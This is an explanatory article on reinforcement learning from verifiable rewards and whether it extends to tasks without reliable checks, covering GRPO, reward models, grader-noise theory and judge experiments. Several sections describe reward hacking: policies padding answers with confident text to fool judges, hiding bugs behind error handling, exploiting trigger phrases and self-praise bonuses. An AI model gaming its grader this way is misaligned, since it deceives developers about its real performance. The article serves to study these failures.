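# Can reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards be extended to tasks that have no reliable reward?

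## Verifiable rewards and the tasks they do not cover

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, and the program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (November 2024), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name, though earlier work had already trained models on checked answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines RLVR by its reward signal, which comes from automatic checks rather than a model of what people prefer, and describes it as a leading way to improve language models at mathematics and code.

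Much of what people want from a language model has no such check. No program can reliably check whether an essay is worth reading, whether medical advice suits the patient, or whether a stranger will be able to modify a piece of software two years from now, though people can judge these things at least in part. Tasks like these are fuzzy tasks. It is an open question whether RLVR can work on them if the checking program is replaced by a language model that grades, a list of criteria, a learned score, or a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with quality.

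### One step of training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of mostly human text. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model on whole responses. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In one training step, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and a grader gives each response a number, the reward. An algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, which determine how much to raise or lower each response's probability, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. The process then repeats with the next prompts.

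*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large run of this kind. The company trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. That makes more than five million graded responses, so it matters a lot that no person has to read them. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for placing the reasoning inside the required tags. Nobody showed the model worked solutions or graded its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

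DeepSeek used an algorithm that its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73. Each wrong answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the two right answers up strongly and the six wrong ones down more gently, and the eight advantages sum to zero. (Some software computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator where this example has eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026),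 a paper on a variant of the update rule, notes that the estimate depends on this convention as well as on the group's size and the diversity of its rewards.)

With one right answer in eight, that answer would get +2.65, so rare successes count for more. With eight right answers or none, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The model therefore has to succeed sometimes for training to reinforce anything. In *DeepSeekMath*, training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not the chance that at least one sample was right. The paper concluded that training had made good answers more frequent without adding much fundamental ability, though it tested only a model that is small by today's standards.

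The same arithmetic can cause problems when the grader is no longer a program. GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, and it rescales them to a standard size. Suppose a grader marks eight essays on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.70 to six of them and 0.71 to two. The advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73, the same as for wrong and right algebra answers. If the 0.01 difference reflects length rather than merit, the policy learns to write longer essays as strongly as it learned to write correct algebra. A grader that is equally generous to every response does no harm, because a constant added to every score cancels out, but errors that favour some responses over others do.

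A reward given only at the end of a response also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which every token of a response gets the same advantage, so when the model reaches a right answer through a muddled step, training reinforces that step too.

One more term completes the objective. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

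average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Tulu 3* took this objective from earlier work on training with human preferences and changed only the source of the reward. Training can therefore run with any grader, even an inaccurate one, and *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a learned grader. It is harder to get the policy to learn the intended behavior from a substitute grader.

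### Reward functions, value functions and reward models

A reward function assigns a number to a finished piece of work. A value function estimates, part-way through, what reward the finished work will get. In Go, the reward comes when somebody wins, and a value function might estimate the winner from the board after forty moves. In programming, the reward might be 1 if the finished patch passes its tests, and a value function might estimate that a half-written patch has a 60% chance of passing. Because a value function only predicts the reward, it doesn't measure readability unless the reward does.

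Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that *Tulu 3* used, trains a value model alongside the policy, usually of similar size. GRPO saves memory by dropping the value model and comparing each response's reward with the group's mean. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues against using a value model because a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes the beginning of a response a poor guide to how it will end.

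Where no program can supply the reward, the usual substitute has been a reward model, a model trained to output a score. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers compared responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, sets out the simple and common way to do the fitting, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

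P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that the labellers made, that is, minimising −log P(A preferred to B) over all the pairs in which they chose A.

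The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scale until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The fitted score also reflects what the labellers chose but not why. If they tend to prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, confident answers get higher scores whether or not they are right.

Classical reinforcement learning did not have this problem in the same form because, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers treated the reward as a fixed part of the environment, like the rules of a game. A designer has to build a reward model, however, and can make mistakes in doing so.

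In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a post that Willison (2024) excerpted on his weblog. Karpathy argued that it is a proxy for what looks good to human raters, which is a different objective from solving the problem. He added that nobody can train against it for long, because training soon produces responses that exploit its flaws. The Decoder reported that he drew a comparison with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played simulated games against itself and maximised its wins. If DeepMind had used human feedback instead, he said, people would have made perhaps 100,000 comparisons between board positions, and AlphaGo would have trained on a model of their preferences.

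Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, at production scale. He asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke, or rewriting some Java code in Python. A month later OpenAI introduced o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. But developers trained such models mainly on mathematics, code and closely related problems, so his point about open domains still stood.

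### Why DeepSeek kept to rules in January 2025

DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company had found that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds ways to score highly without doing the task as intended. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set, because their correctness is hard to determine, and kept problems whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation.

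*Tulu 3* had reported evidence for the same conclusion two months earlier. In its experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward gave worse results than the verified reward alone. The test was narrow because the reward model had little to add where a program could already check the answer.

However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards alone, wrote poorly readable text that sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and its performance in writing and open-domain question answering was limited. DeepSeek therefore added reward models for helpfulness and safety when it trained the full DeepSeek-R1. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences by judging each pair four times with the order of the responses randomised. The so-called human preferences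 were therefore in practice those of a judge, meaning a language model that grades responses. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement-learning stage, because it found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. This is good evidence of harm to the model, but Codeforces results do not measure helpfulness, so they cannot show that the responses became less helpful.

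The final stage also brought large gains on two benchmarks of open-ended answers. The score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. Both benchmarks use a language model to pick the better answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain a careful human reader would have seen. A week after its release, R1 also shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models and vote for the better one. But those votes reflect the whole training process, so they do not show how much the reward models contributed.

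*DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which it is hard to build a reliable reward, and calls scaling pure reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. This was only one company's judgement about the reward models it had at the time, but it explains why so much of the early progress came in mathematics and code.

### From exact answers to matters of taste

Training with verifiable rewards requires an easy way to check outputs, and a question can have a right answer without offering one, as Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run a laboratory experiment to find it. Conversely, a grader can easily check whether a poem satisfies a list of formal constraints, even though there is no single right poem.

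| Kind of task | Example | What a grader can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A competition problem with a numerical result | Whether the answer matches the known one | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Explicit constraints | A reply of a set length that avoids certain words | Whether the reply obeys the constraints | Whether the reply is any good |
| Free-form answer with a reference | An explanation in physics, beside a model solution | Whether the two agree, in a judge's reading | Good answers that differ from the reference |
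| Partly checkable work | A new feature in a piece of software | Whether the feature behaves as the tests require | Design, clarity, future cost |
| Matter of taste | A joke or a short story | Little beyond length and form | Nearly everything |

A task's place in this table depends partly on how much work people have put into building a way to check it. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site. The official tests for these problems were not public, so DeepSeek prompted a language model to write programs that generate test inputs. It then threw out the tests that known correct solutions failed and kept the ones that caught known wrong solutions.

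Tasks further down the table need a different kind of grader. When an answer is a paragraph, string matching fails, so a language model instead of a program has to judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 this way to select examples for supervised training. Without a reference, a developer can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the language model marks as met or not met. In both cases, the model can make mistakes that favour some responses over others, the kind of error that GRPO amplifies.

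Software falls between tasks that can be verified and tasks that cannot, which makes it the most useful example. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares its behaviour with what the test's author expected. Tests can check a good deal, including part of Karpathy's Java question, because one can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The comparison does not show whether a Python programmer would want to work on the resulting Python code.

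DeepSeek's training data included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub projects, with success defined as passing all the unit tests. If a model writes eight fixes for one of these bugs and all eight pass, each gets a reward of 1. The standard deviation is then zero, so training doesn't reinforce any fix over the others, even if one changes three lines, another copies a long function and edits the copy, and a third leaves a password in the source code. If the three-line fix fails one obscure test and the copied function passes, training reinforces the copy instead. Unit tests check how code behaves, but they don't ordinarily check whether it is readable, secure or easy to change. A team can write tests for some known security flaws, but tests for ease of change are harder to write because they depend on requests nobody has made yet.

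A reliable check can still be too slow to use widely in training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that long evaluation times kept DeepSeek from applying large-scale reinforcement learning widely to software engineering. From DeepSeek-V3 to R1, the score rose from 36.2 to 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, but only from 42.0 to 49.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which draws on real GitHub issues. DeepSeek attributed the weaker result on engineering tasks to the small amount of training on them.

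### Three questions in one

No single experiment can show whether RLVR extends to fuzzy tasks, but the evidence can address three narrower questions. A favourable answer to one does not imply a favourable answer to the others.

A reward signal for tasks without verifiable rewards would have to agree with good human judgement often enough, at a price low enough for millions of responses. Toner favours language models as judges for their flexibility, since a developer can ask them to evaluate almost anything, and she points out that people routinely recognise good work they could not have produced, such as a well-designed logo. But she also notes that nothing guarantees the evaluation tracks what the developer cares about. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, includes the question of when right-or-wrong rewards carry enough information to learn from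 and when a task needs richer supervision.

A grader may agree with experts on ordinary responses and still fail on the responses a policy writes after thousands of steps of training to raise its score. Testing the grader beforehand cannot rule this out, because those responses do not exist yet. A second measure of quality, kept out of training, can reveal over-optimisation, where the wanted quality starts to fall while the reward still rises.

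If training on checkable tasks like mathematics and code also makes a model better at legal analysis or software design, the lack of a reward for those tasks matters less. Toner sees some hope in habits that reasoning models seem to have picked up from such training, like noticing a mistake and backtracking, or breaking a problem into smaller pieces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's limited writing ability is a reason for caution. Transfer between tasks would have to be strong to replace a direct reward, but a developer could benefit from it without building a grader for essays.

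## What theory says about optimising an imperfect reward

Even the programs that check mathematics answers make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of one dataset in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. RLVR still improves models at mathematics, so training can succeed with an imperfect grader. Whether it does depends less on how many mistakes the grader makes than on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

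### Random mistakes weaken the signal

Suppose a grader accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. If the policy is right with probability p, its expected reward is

a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

Suppose a grader rewards correct answers with probability a = 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability b = 0.2. A policy that is right 30% of the time then has an expected reward of 0.41, and one that is right 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.48. The more accurate policy still gets the higher reward, but the gap is 0.07 instead of the 0.10 a perfect grader would give, because the grader's errors multiply it by a − b. If a equals b, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if a is smaller than b, training makes the model worse.

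GRPO complicates this slightly because it divides by the spread of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the average advantage of a right answer minus that of a wrong one:

advantage gap = (a − b) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the grader actually gives. With p = 0.3, a perfect grader produces a gap of 2.18. The grader above produces 1.42. A very poor grader, with a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, produces 0.20, so it pushes about a tenth as hard as the perfect one but in the same direction. From this gap they derive how fast the success rate changes during training:

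dp/dt = η × (a − b)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except a − b is positive, so the model learns if a is larger than b and unlearns if a is smaller. When a is larger, the success rate climbs towards 100%, and noise in the grader affects only how long that takes, though the delay can be large. Late in training with a perfect grader, the remaining errors fall in proportion to 1/t², so a tenfold reduction takes about three times as much training. If the grader sometimes rejects right answers, they fall in proportion to 1/t, and the same reduction takes ten times as much.

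To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and corrupted the rewards at random. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when a was larger than b and fell when a was smaller. These results are good evidence about the direction of learning, but the claim that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy is about unlimited training, and these runs made only two passes over the data. The basic equation also describes average behaviour, so it leaves out random variation within a group of eight or sixteen responses, which matters most when a − b is small.

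If a developer knows a and b, it is possible to undo the distortion. Cai and colleagues replace each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − b) ÷ (a − b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29. The average reward is then 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because standardising the rewards within each group cancels it. The researchers therefore skip that standardisation and use the corrected rewards directly in the update. They also derive a second correction that needs only the rate of wrongful rejections, which they estimate during training by having a small judge check a random sample of rejected answers.

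The second correction helped in practice. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3 before training, 31.6 after training with a rule-based checker, and 33.7 with the correction added. Using a judge's verdicts directly as the reward gave 27.0. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the judge's verdicts lowered the average from 12.6 to 8.7. If the judge's mistakes had been random and it had accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, training should still have improved the model, only more slowly, so at least one of those conditions did not hold.

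The theory assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. It requires a to be larger than b, both rates to be the same for every prompt and response, and the mistakes to be unrelated to anything the policy varies apart from correctness. Cai and colleagues deliberately broke the second condition. Their grader still accepted 20% of wrong answers, but the share of correct answers it rejected depended on the answer's format, at 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The grader was better than chance in every format, yet uncorrected training left the model at 17.6, below the 20.3 it had scored without training. Both corrections brought it above 31, even though they assumed uniform rates. The experiment used one small model and artificial errors, but it shows that training can make a model worse even when the grader is informative on every kind of response.

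### Mistakes the policy can steer

The rate b is not a fixed property of a grader if it depends on how a response is written, because the policy controls how it writes. Suppose the policy can answer honestly or pad its answers with confident, official-sounding text. The grader accepts 90% of right answers in both cases, but padding makes wrong answers much harder to spot:

| Strategy | True success rate p | Wrongful acceptance b | Expected reward b + (0.9 − b)p |
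|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Padded | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

Training therefore moves the policy towards padding, which raises the reward by half and cuts the true success rate by two-thirds. Within each strategy, the grader is still better than chance. If it had wrongly accepted 20% of answers under both, the padded strategy would have earned 0.27, less than the honest one. With the actual grader, the honest strategy would have to be right 61% of the time to earn as much as the padded one.

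A programmer could make the same trade. Instead of finding the cause of a bug, they could wrap the failing code in error handling that hides the failure and add a comment explaining why this is robust. If a judge finds this kind of patch harder to fault, a policy can earn more reward by writing it more often, without any of its patches getting better.

Correcting the rewards with the grader's overall error rates doesn't help here, because it shifts and scales every reward in the same way and leaves 0.63 above 0.41. Using a separate rate for each strategy would recover the true values of 0.3 and 0.1, but the developer would need to know b for every strategy, including those the policy has not discovered yet.

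The example assumes that the policy can change its style more easily than its success rate. A right answer has a 90% chance of acceptance in either style, so a policy that learned to be right every time would earn 0.9 on average and gain nothing from padding. That may sometimes happen in mathematics, since models do learn to solve the problems. It is less likely when the task is hard and the trick is easy, and once the policy stops giving honest answers, the grader no longer has any to compare.

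Judges do have weaknesses of this kind. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Error rates can also change as the model being graded improves. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors in RLVR, one grader that worked without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so its b rose from 0.32 to 0.83. That comparison used fixed sets of responses. According to the review, nobody has directly measured how much such audits understate the problem during reinforcement learning.

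The harm from a grader error also depends on how reliably the policy can exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an experimental study of grader errors, tested a rule that wrongly accepted responses containing a trigger associated with the word "python". When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a clean reward.

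Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias towards certain features, and random noise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. In six of eight settings the policy learned to collect the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by rubric, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. In the other two settings the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded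 feature to begin with. A training run can therefore end before the policy discovers a flaw in the judge that it might exploit in a longer run.

### Proxies that cannot go wrong

A developer might hope to choose a proxy reward so well that raising it can never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied whether such proxies exist. They call a proxy hackable if the set of possible policies contains two, π and π′, for which

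proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

where each expression stands for the policy's expected reward. In other words, some change of policy makes the proxy better and the real outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out one room of equal value never reverses the ranking of two outcomes. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

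Even the proxy that covered two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, half the time, both the proxy and the true reward are 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen, the proxy is 0 and the true reward is 1. Switching from the kitchen to the half-cleaned attic therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved an equally strict general result. If the set of policies contains an open set, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. An open set is roughly a region with volume, in which one can adjust every action's probability slightly in any direction without leaving. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Two linear functions that slope in different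 directions must rank some pair of points differently in any region with volume. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets have volume too.

For a finite set of policies the conclusion reverses. Some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided the policies do not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the second theorem. It is needed because on a line, any two rewards either agree or disagree completely, unless one of them is constant.

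Neither theorem describes language model training well. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot adjust the probability of each text independently, and the set of policies it can represent lacks the volume that the first theorem requires. A training run visits only a finite sequence of these policies, and the second theorem guarantees that some imperfect proxy would be safe for that sequence. But nobody knows the sequence in advance, and the theorem does not guarantee that a developer's judge is such a proxy.

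The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, no matter how small the loss is or how unlikely training is to find that pair. Even a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes to solve climate change counts as reward hacking. So the result does not mean that training on a given judge will fail, but it does rule out showing that training will succeed by proving the judge safe for every policy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

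*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to how people train models. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and it counts optimising the proxy as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than it was under that policy. A model that starts out honest and ends up padding meets this definition, because its success rate falls from 30% to 10%. If padding instead raised a model's success rate from 5% to 10%, it would not count as reward hacking, even though the reward would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

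### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

The standard limit on optimisation is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model on the assumption that the grader is fairly accurate on the kind of responses that model writes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely. They model the proxy reward as true quality plus error, and whether the penalty fails depends on how often the error takes extreme values.

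An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the starting model's chance of writing a response with a proxy reward above x is 1/x². Now change the policy so that it writes such responses with probability 10/x. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward, however large x is. The KL cost is roughly

new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

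For x = 1,000, the new probability is 1% and the old one is one in a million, so the KL divergence is about 0.09. For x = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00016. The policy can get the same reward for almost no penalty by producing ever rarer and more extreme errors, and making β larger doesn't prevent this. True quality doesn't improve, because nearly all of the policy's responses stay as they were.

With a light tail, the penalty stays high. If the chance of a reward above x is e^(−x), for example, the penalty for the same change is about 10 whether x is 1,000 or 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

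Heavy tails are probably not the main danger for the graders in this field. A rubric score between 0 and 1 has no extreme values, and the paper notes that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. The researchers also examined two open reward models. Scores looked roughly normal on text written by a language model, though one model's results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting, though a stronger search might. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

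Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured true quality falling as optimisation continued, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are linked. They show that optimisation can fail to improve quality even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, the grader is erratic on ordinary responses and exact on very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary responses that the grader happens to overrate, so selecting for high scores doesn't improve quality. A judge that recognises excellent and terrible code but is easily swayed about everything in between would have this problem.

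The padding example shows how a penalty can fail with a bounded reward. Suppose the starting model pads 5% of its answers and training can change only how often it does so. Padding increases the reward by 0.22, and the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of padding by e^(0.22/β). With β = 0.1, the share of padded answers rises to 32%, and with β = 0.05 it rises to 81%. A larger β would limit padding, but it would also limit a truly better strategy that was equally rare and earned the same extra reward, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the starting model.

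### Why an accurate grader can teach slowly

According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor teacher. People usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the paper shows that learning speed depends on reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the responses the policy is likely to write.

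If a reward model gives eight patches scores from 0.700 to 0.707 in exactly the right order, its accuracy is perfect. But shifting probability from the worst patch to the best barely raises the expected reward, so the training gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward, true or proxy, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the −1/3 power of the variance in the reward model's scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one, if it gives a high score to one good response that the policy already writes occasionally.

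Their experiments used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong reward model as the true reward, so it served as a gold judge. They trained five ordinary reward models and built a sixth from the gold judge by squeezing its scores together without changing their order:

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% |
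| Reward model trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold judge with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. One of the imperfect models raised it faster than training on the gold judge did for roughly the first two passes over the data. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. After one pass, improvement in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to separate variance from accuracy, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful.

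This result applies better to a finite training run than the others do, because it concerns how much a model improves in the time available. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the comparisons between reward models also assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, which no language model has. The same pattern appeared in experiments that relaxed these assumptions, but they mostly used an algorithm that does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so the narrow range of the eight patches' scores would not weaken its updates.

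That rescaling helps only if the small differences in score reflect differences in quality. Suppose half the patches are good, good patches score 0.01 higher than bad ones on average, and a judge's repeated scores for the same patch have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then about 99% of the variance within a group is noise, and GRPO enlarges the noise along with the signal.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with publicly available reward models, where the best choice differed between the language models they trained. This may partly explain why Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that cheap judges can train models well and that agreement with a stronger judge did not reliably identify the best one. Accuracy on responses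 from other sources does not measure how well a grader separates the policy's own attempts.

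## Experiments with free-form answers and proofs

The nearest extension of RLVR is to questions that have a right answer but no simple program to recognise it. Students could phrase a four-word answer on a law exam in a dozen ways, and a correct proof may look nothing like the one in the textbook. Experts would mostly agree on which answers to accept, so a grader has a definite standard to meet, unlike a grader of short stories.

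### Comparing an answer with a reference

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used Chinese multiple-choice exam questions from 48 college subjects, including medicine, law, economics, psychology and civil engineering. They removed the wrong options, kept the right one as the reference answer, and had a language model translate the result. One question describes an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments and asks what it belongs to. The reference is "self-awareness guidance", so a string match would reject the answer "building self-awareness". In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Su and colleagues estimated that rules could check only 45.4% of such questions, compared with 60.3% of a set of school mathematics problems.

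In their method, the policy writes out its reasoning and puts its answer on the last line. A judge reads the question, the reference and that last line, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward is either this verdict or a soft score based on how probable the judge finds each verdict:

soft score = P(1) ÷ (P(0) + P(1))

If the judge assigns probability 0.6 to a verdict of 1 and 0.2 to a verdict of 0, the soft score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A verdict sampled from the same judge would be 1 about three times in four, so the average reward is the same, but the soft score avoids the random variation from sampling.

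A judge with 72 billion parameters is expensive to run on every response, so Su and colleagues trained a smaller one. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with four answers to each, and the large model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded every answer. A model with seven billion parameters then learned from these 160,000 verdicts. Because the answers came from a policy that was still learning, they included the kind of untidy responses that the small judge would meet later. The researchers then trained new policies on 30,000 other questions. (The whole dataset they prepared for release has about 570,000.)

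Before training, the policy answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers raised this to 23.1%. Reinforcement learning, with GRPO or with an older and simpler algorithm called REINFORCE, gave these results:

| Reward | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matching | 24.2% | 22.6% |
| 72B judge, verdict | 26.6% | 25.5% |
| 72B judge, soft score | 30.3% | 27.0% |
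| Trained 7B judge, verdict | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| Trained 7B judge, soft score | 31.2% | 30.3% |
| Untrained 7B judge, soft score | 10.9% | 27.1% |

The small judge did at least as well as its teacher when both gave soft scores. Without the special training, a judge of the same size left the REINFORCE policy worse than it started. Su and colleagues suspect that this judge was underconfident, giving right answers too low a probability. Underconfidence alone should only have slowed learning, so the judge probably also scored some wrong answers above right ones. It is unclear why GRPO worked so much better with this judge.

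More training data widened the accuracy gap between the trained judge and rule-based matching. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy under the trained judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. Under rule-based matching, it fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, almost back to where the policy had started. On school mathematics, Su and colleagues report in their preprint that accuracy under rule-based matching rose from 58.2% to 63.1% at 60,000 examples, then fell to 51.7% at 100,000.

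Su and colleagues attribute the decline to the rigidity of the rules. But a rule that rejected correct paraphrases at random would slow improvement rather than cause a decline. The decline suggests that the policy learned something other than correctness that the rule rewarded, though the paper doesn't identify it. In the preprint's description, the rule checks whether the reference appears in the answer, so a policy could satisfy it by naming several candidates.

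The test scores also have a weakness, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the small judge's teacher, graded the test. A policy that learned to exploit this model's grading errors would score higher in both training and testing. Su and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with human ones on 500 answers and found 92.9% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 overall and 0.73 in the applied sciences, which include medicine. That is good agreement on short answers, but trivial inputs could still fool the model.

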